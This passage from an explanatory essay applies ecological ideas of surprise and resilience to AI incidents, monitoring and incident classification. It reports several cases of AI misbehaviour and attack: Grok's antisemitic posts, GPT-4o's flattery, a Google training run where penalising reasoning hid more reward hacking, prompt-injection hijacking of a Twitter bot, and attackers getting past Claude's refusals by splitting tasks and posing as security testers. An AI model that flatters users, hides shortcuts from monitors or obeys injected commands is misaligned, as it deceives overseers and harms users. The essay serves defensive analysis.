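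The old instructions were presumably meant to make Grok livelier, but xAI had not intended to restore them. It is unclear which tests, if any, the update passed. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether evaluations had shown signs of trouble before two other updates, on May 14 and July 4. Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after the May update, and xAI promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes to its prompts. The July code update may have bypassed those checks because it changed the instructions indirectly.

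xAI lacked a test of the whole system on hostile threads. According to a copy of the company's statement in *groks instructies*, xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 pm on July 8, some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies. If xAI had run those simulations on July 7 and included a few hateful threads, it would very probably have found the problem.

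A second change makes the cause less certain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had revised Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction resembles one of the lines xAI later blamed. The company's ablations are better evidence than the timing, but outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have done the same damage without the newer one.

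### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Google's case occurred during training rather than deployment and affected no users, but it shows more clearly than the other two how an intervention can spoil the measure people use to judge it.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text partly to look for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

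According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, so someone who counted only those words would have thought the penalty was working.

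If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's descriptions of its work fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from about 11 to 46. The essential measure was a hack count that did not depend on those descriptions. The run did not contribute to any product, so there was no release to reverse.

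For comparison, Google did a similar run with the reasoning removed from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, since models can also find more shortcuts just from more training.

### Treating each change as an experiment

Holling's answer to such problems was adaptive management, which he developed with Carl Walters and others in the 1970s. Managers treat a policy as an experiment. They write down what they expect and at least one rival explanation, choose an action that helps distinguish between them, measure the result and revise the policy.

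In 1996, US officials released a week-long artificial flood from Glen Canyon Dam, expecting it to lift sand from the riverbed and rebuild sandbars in the Grand Canyon. The sandbars grew, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and many of the gains soon washed away. Officials later timed floods to follow storms that brought new sand into the river.

In 2007 Walters counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management and judged most of them failures because nobody carried out the planned experiment. A fishery has only one stock to experiment on, and closing the fishery for a ten-year experiment is expensive. AI developers, by contrast, can run the old and new versions of a model side by side. They can also follow Holling's advice in Environment Canada's summary to try new ideas in a "safe-fail" setting, where a failure will do little damage.

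For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have written down that a signal based on approval might make the model more helpful or just more agreeable. Thumbs-up ratings would rise in either case, so they can't show which happened. A better test would give the old and updated versions the same thousand seriously flawed business plans and count how often each points out the flaws.

To separate the effect of a change from everything else that happens at the same time, ecologists often use a before-after-control-impact design. They measure a place that the change will affect and a similar place that it will not, both before and after. The estimated effect is

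(after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company counts complaints per thousand conversations:

| Group | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the update | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Users without the update | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Complaints rose from 4 to 7 per thousand. The update accounts for 1 of the 3 extra complaints, and something else caused the other 2, perhaps a news story that made users more critical. A change-point alarm might detect the rise, but it couldn't show how much of it came from the update.

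The company would need a lot of data to be confident in that result. With 10,000 conversations in each group and period, the estimate of 1 has a margin of error of nearly 3. With 100,000, the margin is about 0.9, just small enough to rule out zero effect. A small test can easily miss an effect that would produce thousands of complaints in a product with millions of daily conversations.

The design also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Random assignment makes this plausible, but comparing one country with another does not, because an election or a school holiday may affect only one of them. The groups must also not influence each other. Grok's replies were public, so hateful posts from an updated version could have appeared in threads that the old version then replied to.

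Even a perfect comparison can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test had a control group, and its finding that test users liked the new version may well have been accurate. When a company releases several changes together, it should also test them in combination for side effects, because each change may look harmless alone. If the combination fails, testing versions with one change removed can help find the cause, as xAI's ablations did.

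### What staged release can and cannot reveal

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to perhaps 1% of users, checks the results, and then extends it to 10%, 50% and finally everyone. This limits how many people encounter a fault, and it works best for faults that are common, appear quickly and affect something the developer measures.

Rare faults can go unnoticed in the early stages. If a harmful reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of it occurring at least once, and somebody still has to recognise it. Faults also take longer to appear in the early stages. One that appears every hour at full traffic will appear about once every four days at 1% of traffic.

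Slow effects are even harder to detect, because a rollout stage that lasts a week can't show how people will behave after months with a flattering chatbot. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A developer can address this by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has switched.

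Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose the invented robotaxi company, whose staff can answer 600 requests an hour, installs an update that makes each car send two requests an hour instead of one every two hours. If only eight of the 800 cars get the update, demand rises from 400 to 412 requests an hour, and nobody notices a problem. If every car gets it, about 500 cars end up waiting. The company could have predicted this from the eight cars by measuring requests per car, but not by watching for delays.

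A staged release of the Grok update would probably have reduced the harm, because the faulty replies were blatant. xAI could have gone further by having the updated system write replies without posting them. Instead, the public saw the faults as they occurred. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes an early response in which xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly.

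Releasing GPT-4o in smaller stages with the same measurements would have changed little, because OpenAI went ahead on the basis of the test group's ratings. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that ratings don't capture, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may not resemble those who ask it for advice in a crisis.

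## Events that few or no people had imagined

Developers mostly test for harms that somebody has thought of, which leaves out unprecedented events. Investigators have to search for earlier descriptions of an event before calling it unprecedented, and they will often find some.

### Strict and imaginable surprise

In 1998, Stephen Schneider, B. L. Turner and Holly Morehouse Garriga distinguished strict surprises from imaginable ones, which they described as departures from the expectations of a definable community, such as engineers or officials. Nobody can anticipate a strict surprise, because anyone who anticipates an event already knows something about it. But the Aspen Global Change Institute's workshop account, *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, argues that most events people call surprises were knowable in some way.

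It recalls that Senator Bill Bradley once asked a panel of atmospheric scientists what surprises they had in mind. They replied that nobody can know a surprise in advance, and then named several, including sudden changes in ocean currents, methane from melting permafrost and breakthroughs in the price of alternative energy.

The workshop mapped what people can know about an outcome. The examples in this table are invented:

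| State of knowledge | Meaning | Example for a chatbot's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | People know the outcome and its probability | A server fails about twice a year |
| Uncertainty | People know the outcome but not its probability | A rival may steal the chatbot's instructions |
| Closed ignorance | People could find out but are unwilling or unable to look | Managers discourage reports of bad answers |
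| Epistemological ignorance | Shared assumptions hide the outcome | Engineers assume that a customer's text can't act as a command |
| Phenomenological ignorance | The thing itself is unpredictable with present knowledge | Nobody can predict the exact words of a conversation six months ahead |

Participants attributed most of their examples to closed or epistemological ignorance, which people can in principle reduce. This is encouraging, but the sample was biased because nobody could have brought a surprise that was still unimaginable.

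### A hospital that could not restart its computers

Safety researchers make a similar distinction, taken from Zvi Lanir's work in the 1980s. A situational surprise is unexpected but fits what people believe about how things work, whereas a fundamental surprise contradicts those beliefs. *Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019) compares a situational surprise to winning the lottery with a ticket, and a fundamental surprise to winning without having bought one.

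Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list three other differences between situational and fundamental surprises. People can't say in advance what to watch for in a fundamental surprise. Advance information can prevent a situational surprise, but advance information about a fundamental one is itself the shock. People learn fairly easily from situational surprises but have difficulty learning from fundamental ones.

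In one example, a large teaching hospital lost nearly all its computer systems for 67 hours. A network component failed, which was a situational surprise, since the hospital had suffered a similar failure 13 years earlier. Staff replaced the component, but the system wouldn't restart. Modules left over from an abandoned project to make the system more reliable were interfering, and a second piece of hardware had also failed. After staff replaced that hardware, they still couldn't restart the system, because the project had changed the permissions on the start-up files and locked them out.

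The discovery was a fundamental surprise to the IT department, which had believed it understood its own system. It wasn't a strict surprise, because whoever changed the permissions presumably knew about the change. So an event can be a fundamental surprise to one department without being unimaginable or unprecedented.

The hospital cancelled 52 major procedures and diverted at least 70 ambulances, at a direct cost of almost $4 million, but no patients are known to have been injured. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical. The IT department concluded that it should expect more hidden faults, but that lesson hardly spread. Senior managers found a broken component easier to understand, and they were already looking forward to a replacement system.

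### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the text it has to process as one stream, so someone can hide a command in the text, for example by telling a translation program to ignore its directions and write something else. In September 2022 Riley Goodside demonstrated this on GPT-3 in a widely shared post. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Willison (2022) gave the attack the name still used, "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form.

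Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

Some people already knew about prompt injection. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, but did not publish the report until September 22, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the private report, a Twitter user publicly asked whether something like SQL injection would work on GPT-3, and called it "prompt-injection". Security engineers had known since the 1980s about the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

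The attack mainly surprised developers who had built products on GPT-3 and assumed that it would keep instructions and data separate. OpenAI had received a warning, so it could hardly have been surprised that the attack existed.

Security experts were surprised that prompt injection had no remedy like the one for SQL injection, which passes commands and data to the database separately. Willison first hoped for such a remedy, but four days later, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to having no reliable defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, David C explains that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. The comparison with SQL injection had helped people recognise the attack but misled them about the remedy, and in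 2025 David C was still meeting security professionals who made this mistake.

The bot's hijacking was therefore an imaginable surprise, so under the sorting rule its main label has to come from another category, and none fits well. No background condition is known to have drifted, and no second level was involved. "Intervention surprise" comes closest, because the startup had deliberately released something new, but on that reading almost any new product's first failure would count.

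### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was testing defences for a security company.

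Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Some security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical detail for others to check. Even if the attack was the first of its kind, people had described something like it several times:

| Earlier description | What it foresaw or showed | What was missing |
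|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers | AI would take over the laborious parts of cyberattacks | Which systems would do it, and when |
| Experiments by Richard Fang and colleagues in 2024 | A GPT-4 agent hacked 11 of 15 test websites unaided | Real, defended targets |
| Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 | A criminal had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations | A person still directed the operation closely |

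Anthropic wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Its safeguards also failed in part, because the attackers got round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. The NCSC had judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The attack did not contradict that forecast, because people still made the main decisions. The organisations attacked have not said what they expected.

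This was an imaginable surprise too. Its best main label is probably "slow change," because Anthropic's own tests had shown its models' hacking skills doubling in six months, although nobody has identified a threshold.

### What a clean record shows

Operators often take a long period without failures as evidence that a system is safe. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

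p ≈ 3/n

If a system has been used n times without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in their own operations. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300 failures a day in a chatbot with a million daily conversations.

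The rule assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future ones. If 10,000 conversations came from 100 people who each asked much the same thing every time, the evidence may be worth only about 100 trials, which would raise the bound to 3%. Ordinary use also doesn't resemble that of an attacker who searches for weaknesses. In the hospital, years of normal operation included no trials of the locked start-up files (n = 0), because staff had presumably not had to restart the system since the change.

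The bound also no longer holds when the model, its users or the world changes, and an operator may not notice in time. In a test in *Available Guardrails* (2026), the inputs looked the same but the correct outcomes had changed in 2.5% of cases. After 2,000 checks, monitoring had detected the change only 11.3% of the time.

A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will reveal a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 4%.

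*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. A developer can check the bound after every session without invalidating it. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%. The method requires test sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. It also ignores severity, so it gives a new kind of spelling mistake the same weight as a deleted database.

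If a developer can name the failure, it may be possible to forecast how often it will occur across more questions than were tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a particular harmful answer, even when the model normally refused. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions produces the harmful answer once in 100 million (10⁸) attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has halved. If it halves again, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce the harmful answer once in 100 attempts.

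Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000 questions, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This method is useful for a failure such as giving instructions for a poison, but the developer must first choose which failure to forecast.

### Whether analysis can cover the rest

In *Resilience: Accounting for the Noncomputable* (2009), the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter and three colleagues argued that planners concentrate on what they can calculate and neglect the rest. A lake manager may refine a phosphorus forecast for years without asking what an unfamiliar invading species would do. The group recommended that planners keep using models, but use several different ones and listen to people with different views of the problem.

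Eisenberg and colleagues argue that data analysis can help with situational surprises but not, by itself, with fundamental ones. A model can adjust to unexpected data only within the structure its builder gave it, and someone has to notice when that structure is wrong.

One example is California's Oroville Dam. In February 2017 its main spillway cracked during heavy rain, and water began to flow over an emergency spillway that nobody had used in nearly five decades. The hillside below eroded so fast that officials ordered a mass evacuation. The operators then sent far more water down the damaged main spillway than anyone had before, which saved the dam.

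The argument is partly true by definition, because a surprise counts as fundamental only if it contradicts the beliefs built into the model. In practice, it matters how many such surprises somebody could have imagined. Environmental groups had imagined the one at Oroville. In 2005 they warned federal regulators that the hillside could erode and asked for a concrete lining.

A wide search for possible events can turn some fundamental surprises into ordinary risks. The Aspen workshop recommended asking a broad range of experts about extreme outcomes. It also recommended backcasting, which starts from an imagined future and works backwards to the events that could lead there. A developer who imagined a future in which its agent had robbed a bank without triggering any filter might well have thought of an attack split into harmless-looking tasks.

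Nobody seems to have measured how much such exercises reduce surprise. They also produce long lists, and people can know about a danger and still not expect it, as the residents in de Vries's flood study did. Doak's survey of ecologists suggests that experience doesn't prevent surprises either.

### Monitoring without a list of failures

In open-ended review, people regularly read without a checklist, covering a random sample of an AI system's work plus its strangest cases. The strange cases matter because analysts tend to discard them as errors. According to the Aspen Global Change Institute, wrong assumptions about extreme ozone readings delayed the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole.

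Outsiders may see a problem first, as Preamble did, but its private report could not help developers building on GPT-3. It would have been better to warn them in general terms, even before anyone had a remedy.

Near misses are useful because attackers rarely succeed on their first attempt. David C recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and tool use, and investigating failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still practising. In the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic itself detected the activity in mid-September 2025. This limited the damage, but some organisations had already been breached.

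Exercises test how an organization responds to an event, rather than whether it predicted one. The hospital had rehearsed its command system for hurricanes, and the same system worked when its computers failed. An AI operator could switch off its main model for an afternoon, without telling staff why, to see which services stop.

### Preparing for consequences

This monitoring won't catch every strict surprise, so operators also have to limit the damage from causes they haven't identified. They can do this because very different causes can have the same consequences. Wears and Webb point out that another widespread computer failure at the hospital was practically certain, even though nobody could say what would cause it.

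Spare capacity gave the hospital time. It could postpone planned operations, and it sent finance staff, who couldn't issue bills, to carry orders and test results around the building. A company that has replaced its whole support team with a chatbot has no such reserve. Keeping one is expensive and looks wasteful in years without a crisis.

Reversibility means being able to return to an earlier version or undo an action. An email agent could move messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them. Data theft can't be undone, so the operator has to restrict access beforehand. David C endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open the company's files, whatever instructions the email contained.

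Diversity protects against a fault that disables every copy of one system. The Aspen workshop warned against relying on a single technology. A second AI model gives some protection, but different models share many errors, so a procedure that doesn't use AI is a better backup. The hospital had pre-printed armbands for mass casualties, with patient numbers that didn't depend on its computers.

The hospital used the armbands only after another improvisation had gone wrong. Staff had adopted a quick registration method that was almost ready for use, but departments interpreted one of its fields differently and several patients got "lost" in the system. People improvise better with tools they have already tested. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that people should set the goals and limits in an unexpected crisis, but notes that stress narrows attention and worsens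 judgement, and recommends simulations and exercises.

Improvisation also takes time. In 2011 the loss of one power line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes, partly because automatic protection disconnected equipment before operators could respond. A fast AI system therefore needs a safe state, such as refusing all payments above a small amount, that it enters automatically and stays in until someone has worked out what is happening.

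An operator can decide how much of this protection an AI agent needs by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to all the agent's tools. David C treats this as the worst case for prompt injection, and it is also a reasonable estimate for many unknown faults. David C suggests that if the operator couldn't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

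## How well the categories fit the incidents

Fourteen of the cases described so far have a main label. The last column of this table lists the measurement that, in hindsight, would probably have given the earliest warning.

| Case | Main label | Contributing label | Whose expectation failed | Monitor with the earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's degraded answers, 2025 | Intervention surprise | Sudden break | Anthropic | Share of short requests sent to long-input servers |
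| AI-assisted attacks, autumn 2026 | Sudden break | None | Possibly the organisations attacked | CUSUM on daily breach reports |
| ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations | Slow change | None | OpenAI and its users | Same risky message after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Slow change (provisional) | None | Yue | Check for missing instructions after each compaction |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Intervention surprise | Slow change | Probably the clinics | Regular sample of examinations without AI |
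| Google Flu Trends | Slow change | Intervention surprise | Google | Errors against the CDC's later figures |
| San Francisco blackout | Cross-scale interaction | Slow change (probable) | Waymo | Number of cars among dark signals |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Cross-scale interaction | None | Trading firms | Trading volume compared with net purchases, across all firms |
| Waymo cars in freeway closures | Intervention surprise (poor fit) | None | Waymo | Missed closures, listed by software version |
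| GPT-4o's flattery | Intervention surprise | None | OpenAI | Sycophancy test before release |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Intervention surprise | None | xAI | Replies to hostile test threads before release |
| Google's training penalty | Intervention surprise | None | Google | Count of shortcuts that doesn't rely on the model's descriptions |
| Hijacked Twitter bot, 2022 | Intervention surprise (poor fit) | None | The startup | Attempts to override the bot's instructions |
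| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Slow change | None | Anthropic, about the pace | Repeated tests of hacking skill |

Half of the cases in the table are intervention surprises, and none is an event without precedent. Each case is there to illustrate a mechanism, so these counts mean little, and the table can't show how well the categories would fit ordinary incidents.

### Twenty consecutive incidents

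A fairer test uses incidents that nobody picked for the purpose, here the last twenty entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 (numbers 1599 to 1618). The sorting below is new. One reader sorted the entries by their titles, so an investigator with more detail might change several labels.

| Result | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The system did what its user or operator wanted | 10 | Sexual images of real people; a cloned voice in a ransom scam; rent-setting software |
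| Something went wrong, but no kind fits | 6 | False citations in court filings; a map that mislabelled African countries; a robotaxi that entered a smoky fire scene |
| One kind fits | 2 | Facial checks that disrupted access to South African social grants; a Waymo car that stood still while vandals smashed it |
| Several kinds fit | 2 | OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems during a test; a Claude model that published details of a security exploit during a test |

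Both entries in the third row are intervention surprises. South Africa's facial checks are a safeguard, and they reportedly kept some people from getting their grants. The Waymo car had a passenger inside, and if it stayed put because of a rule against driving towards people, that safeguard also contributed to the danger. The two entries in the last row were unexpected results of deliberate tests. The models' growing hacking skill, a slow change, probably contributed to them.

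Only four of the twenty incidents fit any of the kinds. If the twenty were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fits would run from about 6% to 44%. They are not a random sample, because editors' research interests shape each batch, but they don't look unusual for this batch. Vehicles, robots, AI agents and cybersecurity account for 29 of the batch's 148 incidents and four of these twenty, about 20% in both cases. Three of those four fit at least one kind, compared with one of the other sixteen. The kinds seem to suit systems that act on their own much better than systems that produce text and images for people.

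The ten entries in the first row are not surprises by the definition used here. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself may be horrified, but the image generator did what its user asked. A database of harms will always contain many such cases, and a classification of surprises can reasonably leave them out.

The six errors show a more serious gap in the categories. Lawyers who file false citations presumably expected real ones, yet no change, drift or interaction between levels explains the result. Language models have invented citations for years. Kates and Clark's "common events that escape detection or prevention" would describe these cases well. The five kinds leave out that type, and anyone sorting a whole database should probably add it back.

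Specialists' worries also differ from what the records contain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares security experts' ranking of risks from language models with a large collection of incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, while in the incident data prompt injection ranked twelfth and misinformation second. Some of that difference may reflect which failures the press reports.

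### Overlapping labels

*SoK* (2026), a study of what influences responses to cyberattacks, states that the categories of a taxonomy should be mutually exclusive and cover every case. The five kinds of surprise meet neither standard. Four of the fourteen chosen cases have a contributing label, as do two of the four unselected incidents that fit the categories.

The overlap between categories matters most when counting cases. Slow changes are the main label in four of the fourteen cases but appear somewhere in six, and a different tie-break rule would change the main label in some cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsolved whether any incident taxonomy can have exclusive and complete categories without becoming too coarse to be informative. Categories of surprise probably can't, because a company can deliberately change a system that is already drifting, and that case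 fits more than one category. The overlap loses no information if investigators record every label that applies.

### Whether the label changes the choice of monitor

Although the categories overlap, the labels would be useful if they helped operators monitor their systems better. They help most with cross-scale interactions, where the label leads operators to monitor totals for the whole fleet or market rather than single cars or trading programs.

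In all four cases with "slow change" as the main label, the best monitor repeats the same measurement over time. The label is therefore useful for choosing a type of monitor, but the operator still has to work out whether to measure conversation length, retained instructions or something else.

The monitors for intervention surprises have little in common. Comparing measurements before and after an intervention is good general advice, but OpenAI did this for GPT-4o and measured the wrong thing. The "sudden break" category adds almost nothing, since an operator would run a change-point alarm on important measurements anyway.

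Operators also have to choose monitors before an incident, when there is nothing to classify. At that stage, engineers can use the categories only as prompts for thinking about what might go wrong. Nobody has tested whether engineers who use them choose better monitors than engineers who don't.

Even a good set of automated monitors will miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. User complaints should therefore supplement every monitor in the table.

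### Whether two readers would agree

Two people who sort the same incidents will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two readers who both used the main labels in the same proportions as the table of fourteen cases would agree on about 36% of incidents by chance. If they agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect". With 100 incidents, the margin of error for this kappa would be about ±0.12.

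Nobody has measured kappa for the five kinds, but several research groups have measured agreement on other ways of coding AI incidents. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently labelled 150 randomly selected incidents involving children. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The coders disagreed most where the boundaries between categories were vague, such as between improper and malicious use.

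*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts organisations' responses to incidents under 32 labels, with up to five per record. Two annotators reached an overall kappa of 0.76 on 300 records, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of them. Kappa for the rarely used label "conflict of interest protections" was 0.17.

Agreement is higher among people with inside information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of services that run AI models into four groups by cause. They first tried draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When they later relabelled 31 incidents, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89.

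*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (1.00) between its author and an engineer at Meta, who independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes of failure. By the rule of three, they could still disagree on up to about 15% of similar incidents. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label describes a mechanism. In two incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both readers chose the class for the consequence, legal liability, instead of the class for invented content.

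The five kinds would probably score below 0.67 on news reports. Readers would have to identify how the system failed, as the coders of the children's incidents did, and also decide who had expected what and whether anything had been drifting. Engineers with logs and a tested rulebook might do much better.

Language models could inexpensively provide a second set of labels. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five AI security incidents, and any two of them shared, on average, about 71% of the labels that either had used. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 55%. Two years later, Popchanovska and colleagues found that a newer model agreed with each of their annotators more closely (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) than the annotators agreed with each other. The model and the annotators had the same instructions, which may have helped.

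Readers can also record how sure they are about an incident's cause. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), in which readers label causes as known or potential. Labeling is slow, and in 2024 only 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database had GMF labels.

### The case against types

Filbee-Dexter and colleagues avoided all these difficulties in 2017 by not dividing surprises into types. They argued that ecologists had used the word "surprise" in so many ways that their findings were hard to combine. An ecosystem can depart from expectations through a shock, a steady trend, a new process or a change in variability, and more types could always be added. Every surprise involves a gap between what people expect and what happens. Researchers can in principle measure that gap, compare it between groups of people and track how it changes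 as people learn.

The idea of surprise as a gap between expectation and outcome has been applied to Atlantic cod off eastern Canada, where the amount of fish twice differed from what managers expected. In the early 1990s they expected a robust stock, but it collapsed. They then closed the fishery and expected a quick recovery, which didn't come. The collapse did not surprise everyone, because many fishers and scientists had warned of it.

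This approach covers the false citations and the robotaxi in the smoke, which fit none of the five kinds. It also avoids arguments about which label is an incident's main one. Google Flu Trends shows how well it can work, because people could notice the long run of overestimates without a typology.

The size of the gap between expectation and outcome doesn't show what to measure next time. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues attribute the cod collapse to past overfishing and a changed population, but the failed recovery to feedbacks that kept the ecosystem in its new state. A manager who knew only the size of the two gaps would not know whether to count young fish or study the food web. The researchers also recommend looking for drivers that many ecosystems share. That requires grouping the drivers, so the classification would again have to include mechanisms.

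The researchers acknowledge that the gap also has no common unit. A shortfall in cod can be measured in tonnes against a forecast, but there is no obvious way to compare Grok's posts with a stranded taxi.

On balance, the gap is the better test of whether something was a surprise and how large it was, while the mechanisms are more useful for deciding how to respond. The mechanisms work better as descriptions, any number of which can apply to an incident, than as mutually exclusive categories.

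### Where AI systems differ from ecosystems

Unlike a lake, an AI system has designers, specifications and release notes, so investigators can often establish what people expected it to do. Holling's definition of surprise is therefore easier to apply to AI than to ecology. The category "intervention surprise" is less informative for AI, though, because people deliberately built and changed almost everything about an AI system.

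Designers also replace their systems. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, treat AI as a repairable system that is meant to come back "better than new" with each version. They add that a model can age quickly between versions. For example, a program that detects sentiment in posts can start to misread them when slang changes. Slow variables therefore remain useful, especially for conditions outside the model that persist from one version to the next, such as outdated documents or the size of a fleet. Replacement limits early-warning statistics much more, because each new version interrupts the time series they are calculated from.

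Developers can use logs and copies to repeat events that an ecologist can observe only once, so adaptive management and recovery tests should work better for AI than for fisheries. Good logs should also make "sudden break" less common as a main label.

The analogy works less well for attacks. Mishra and colleagues separate intentional failures, which attackers cause, from unintentional ones such as design flaws. Unlike a storm, an attacker can look for a system's weakest point and wait until nobody is monitoring it. Ecological resilience means little if an attacker can choose a small disturbance that the system can't withstand. Early-warning statistics assume that disturbances are roughly random, which attacks aren't. Spare capacity, diversity and limits on damage still help against attackers. A pest that evolves resistance to insecticide is a better comparison than a storm because it too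 responds to the defence.

Rolling back a model removes most hysteresis from the model itself, but hysteresis can persist in whatever the rollback doesn't reach, such as a doctor's lost skill or a user's changed beliefs. It can also persist through model output that has spread across the internet, because developers may train later models on that output.

The most doubtful of the borrowed ideas is that of self-maintaining states. None of the fourteen cases provides good evidence of two stable states. The invented robotaxi queue has a threshold but no hysteresis. If the traffic lights come back on and each moving car returns to one request every two hours, a queue of 700 cars clears in about two hours without further help. "Threshold" is therefore a useful term for AI systems, but calling a change a "regime shift" requires evidence of a feedback that sustains the new state. The best places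 to look for such feedback are systems whose output becomes their input, such as a recommender that learns from the choices it has influenced.

### Rival explanations of the same cases

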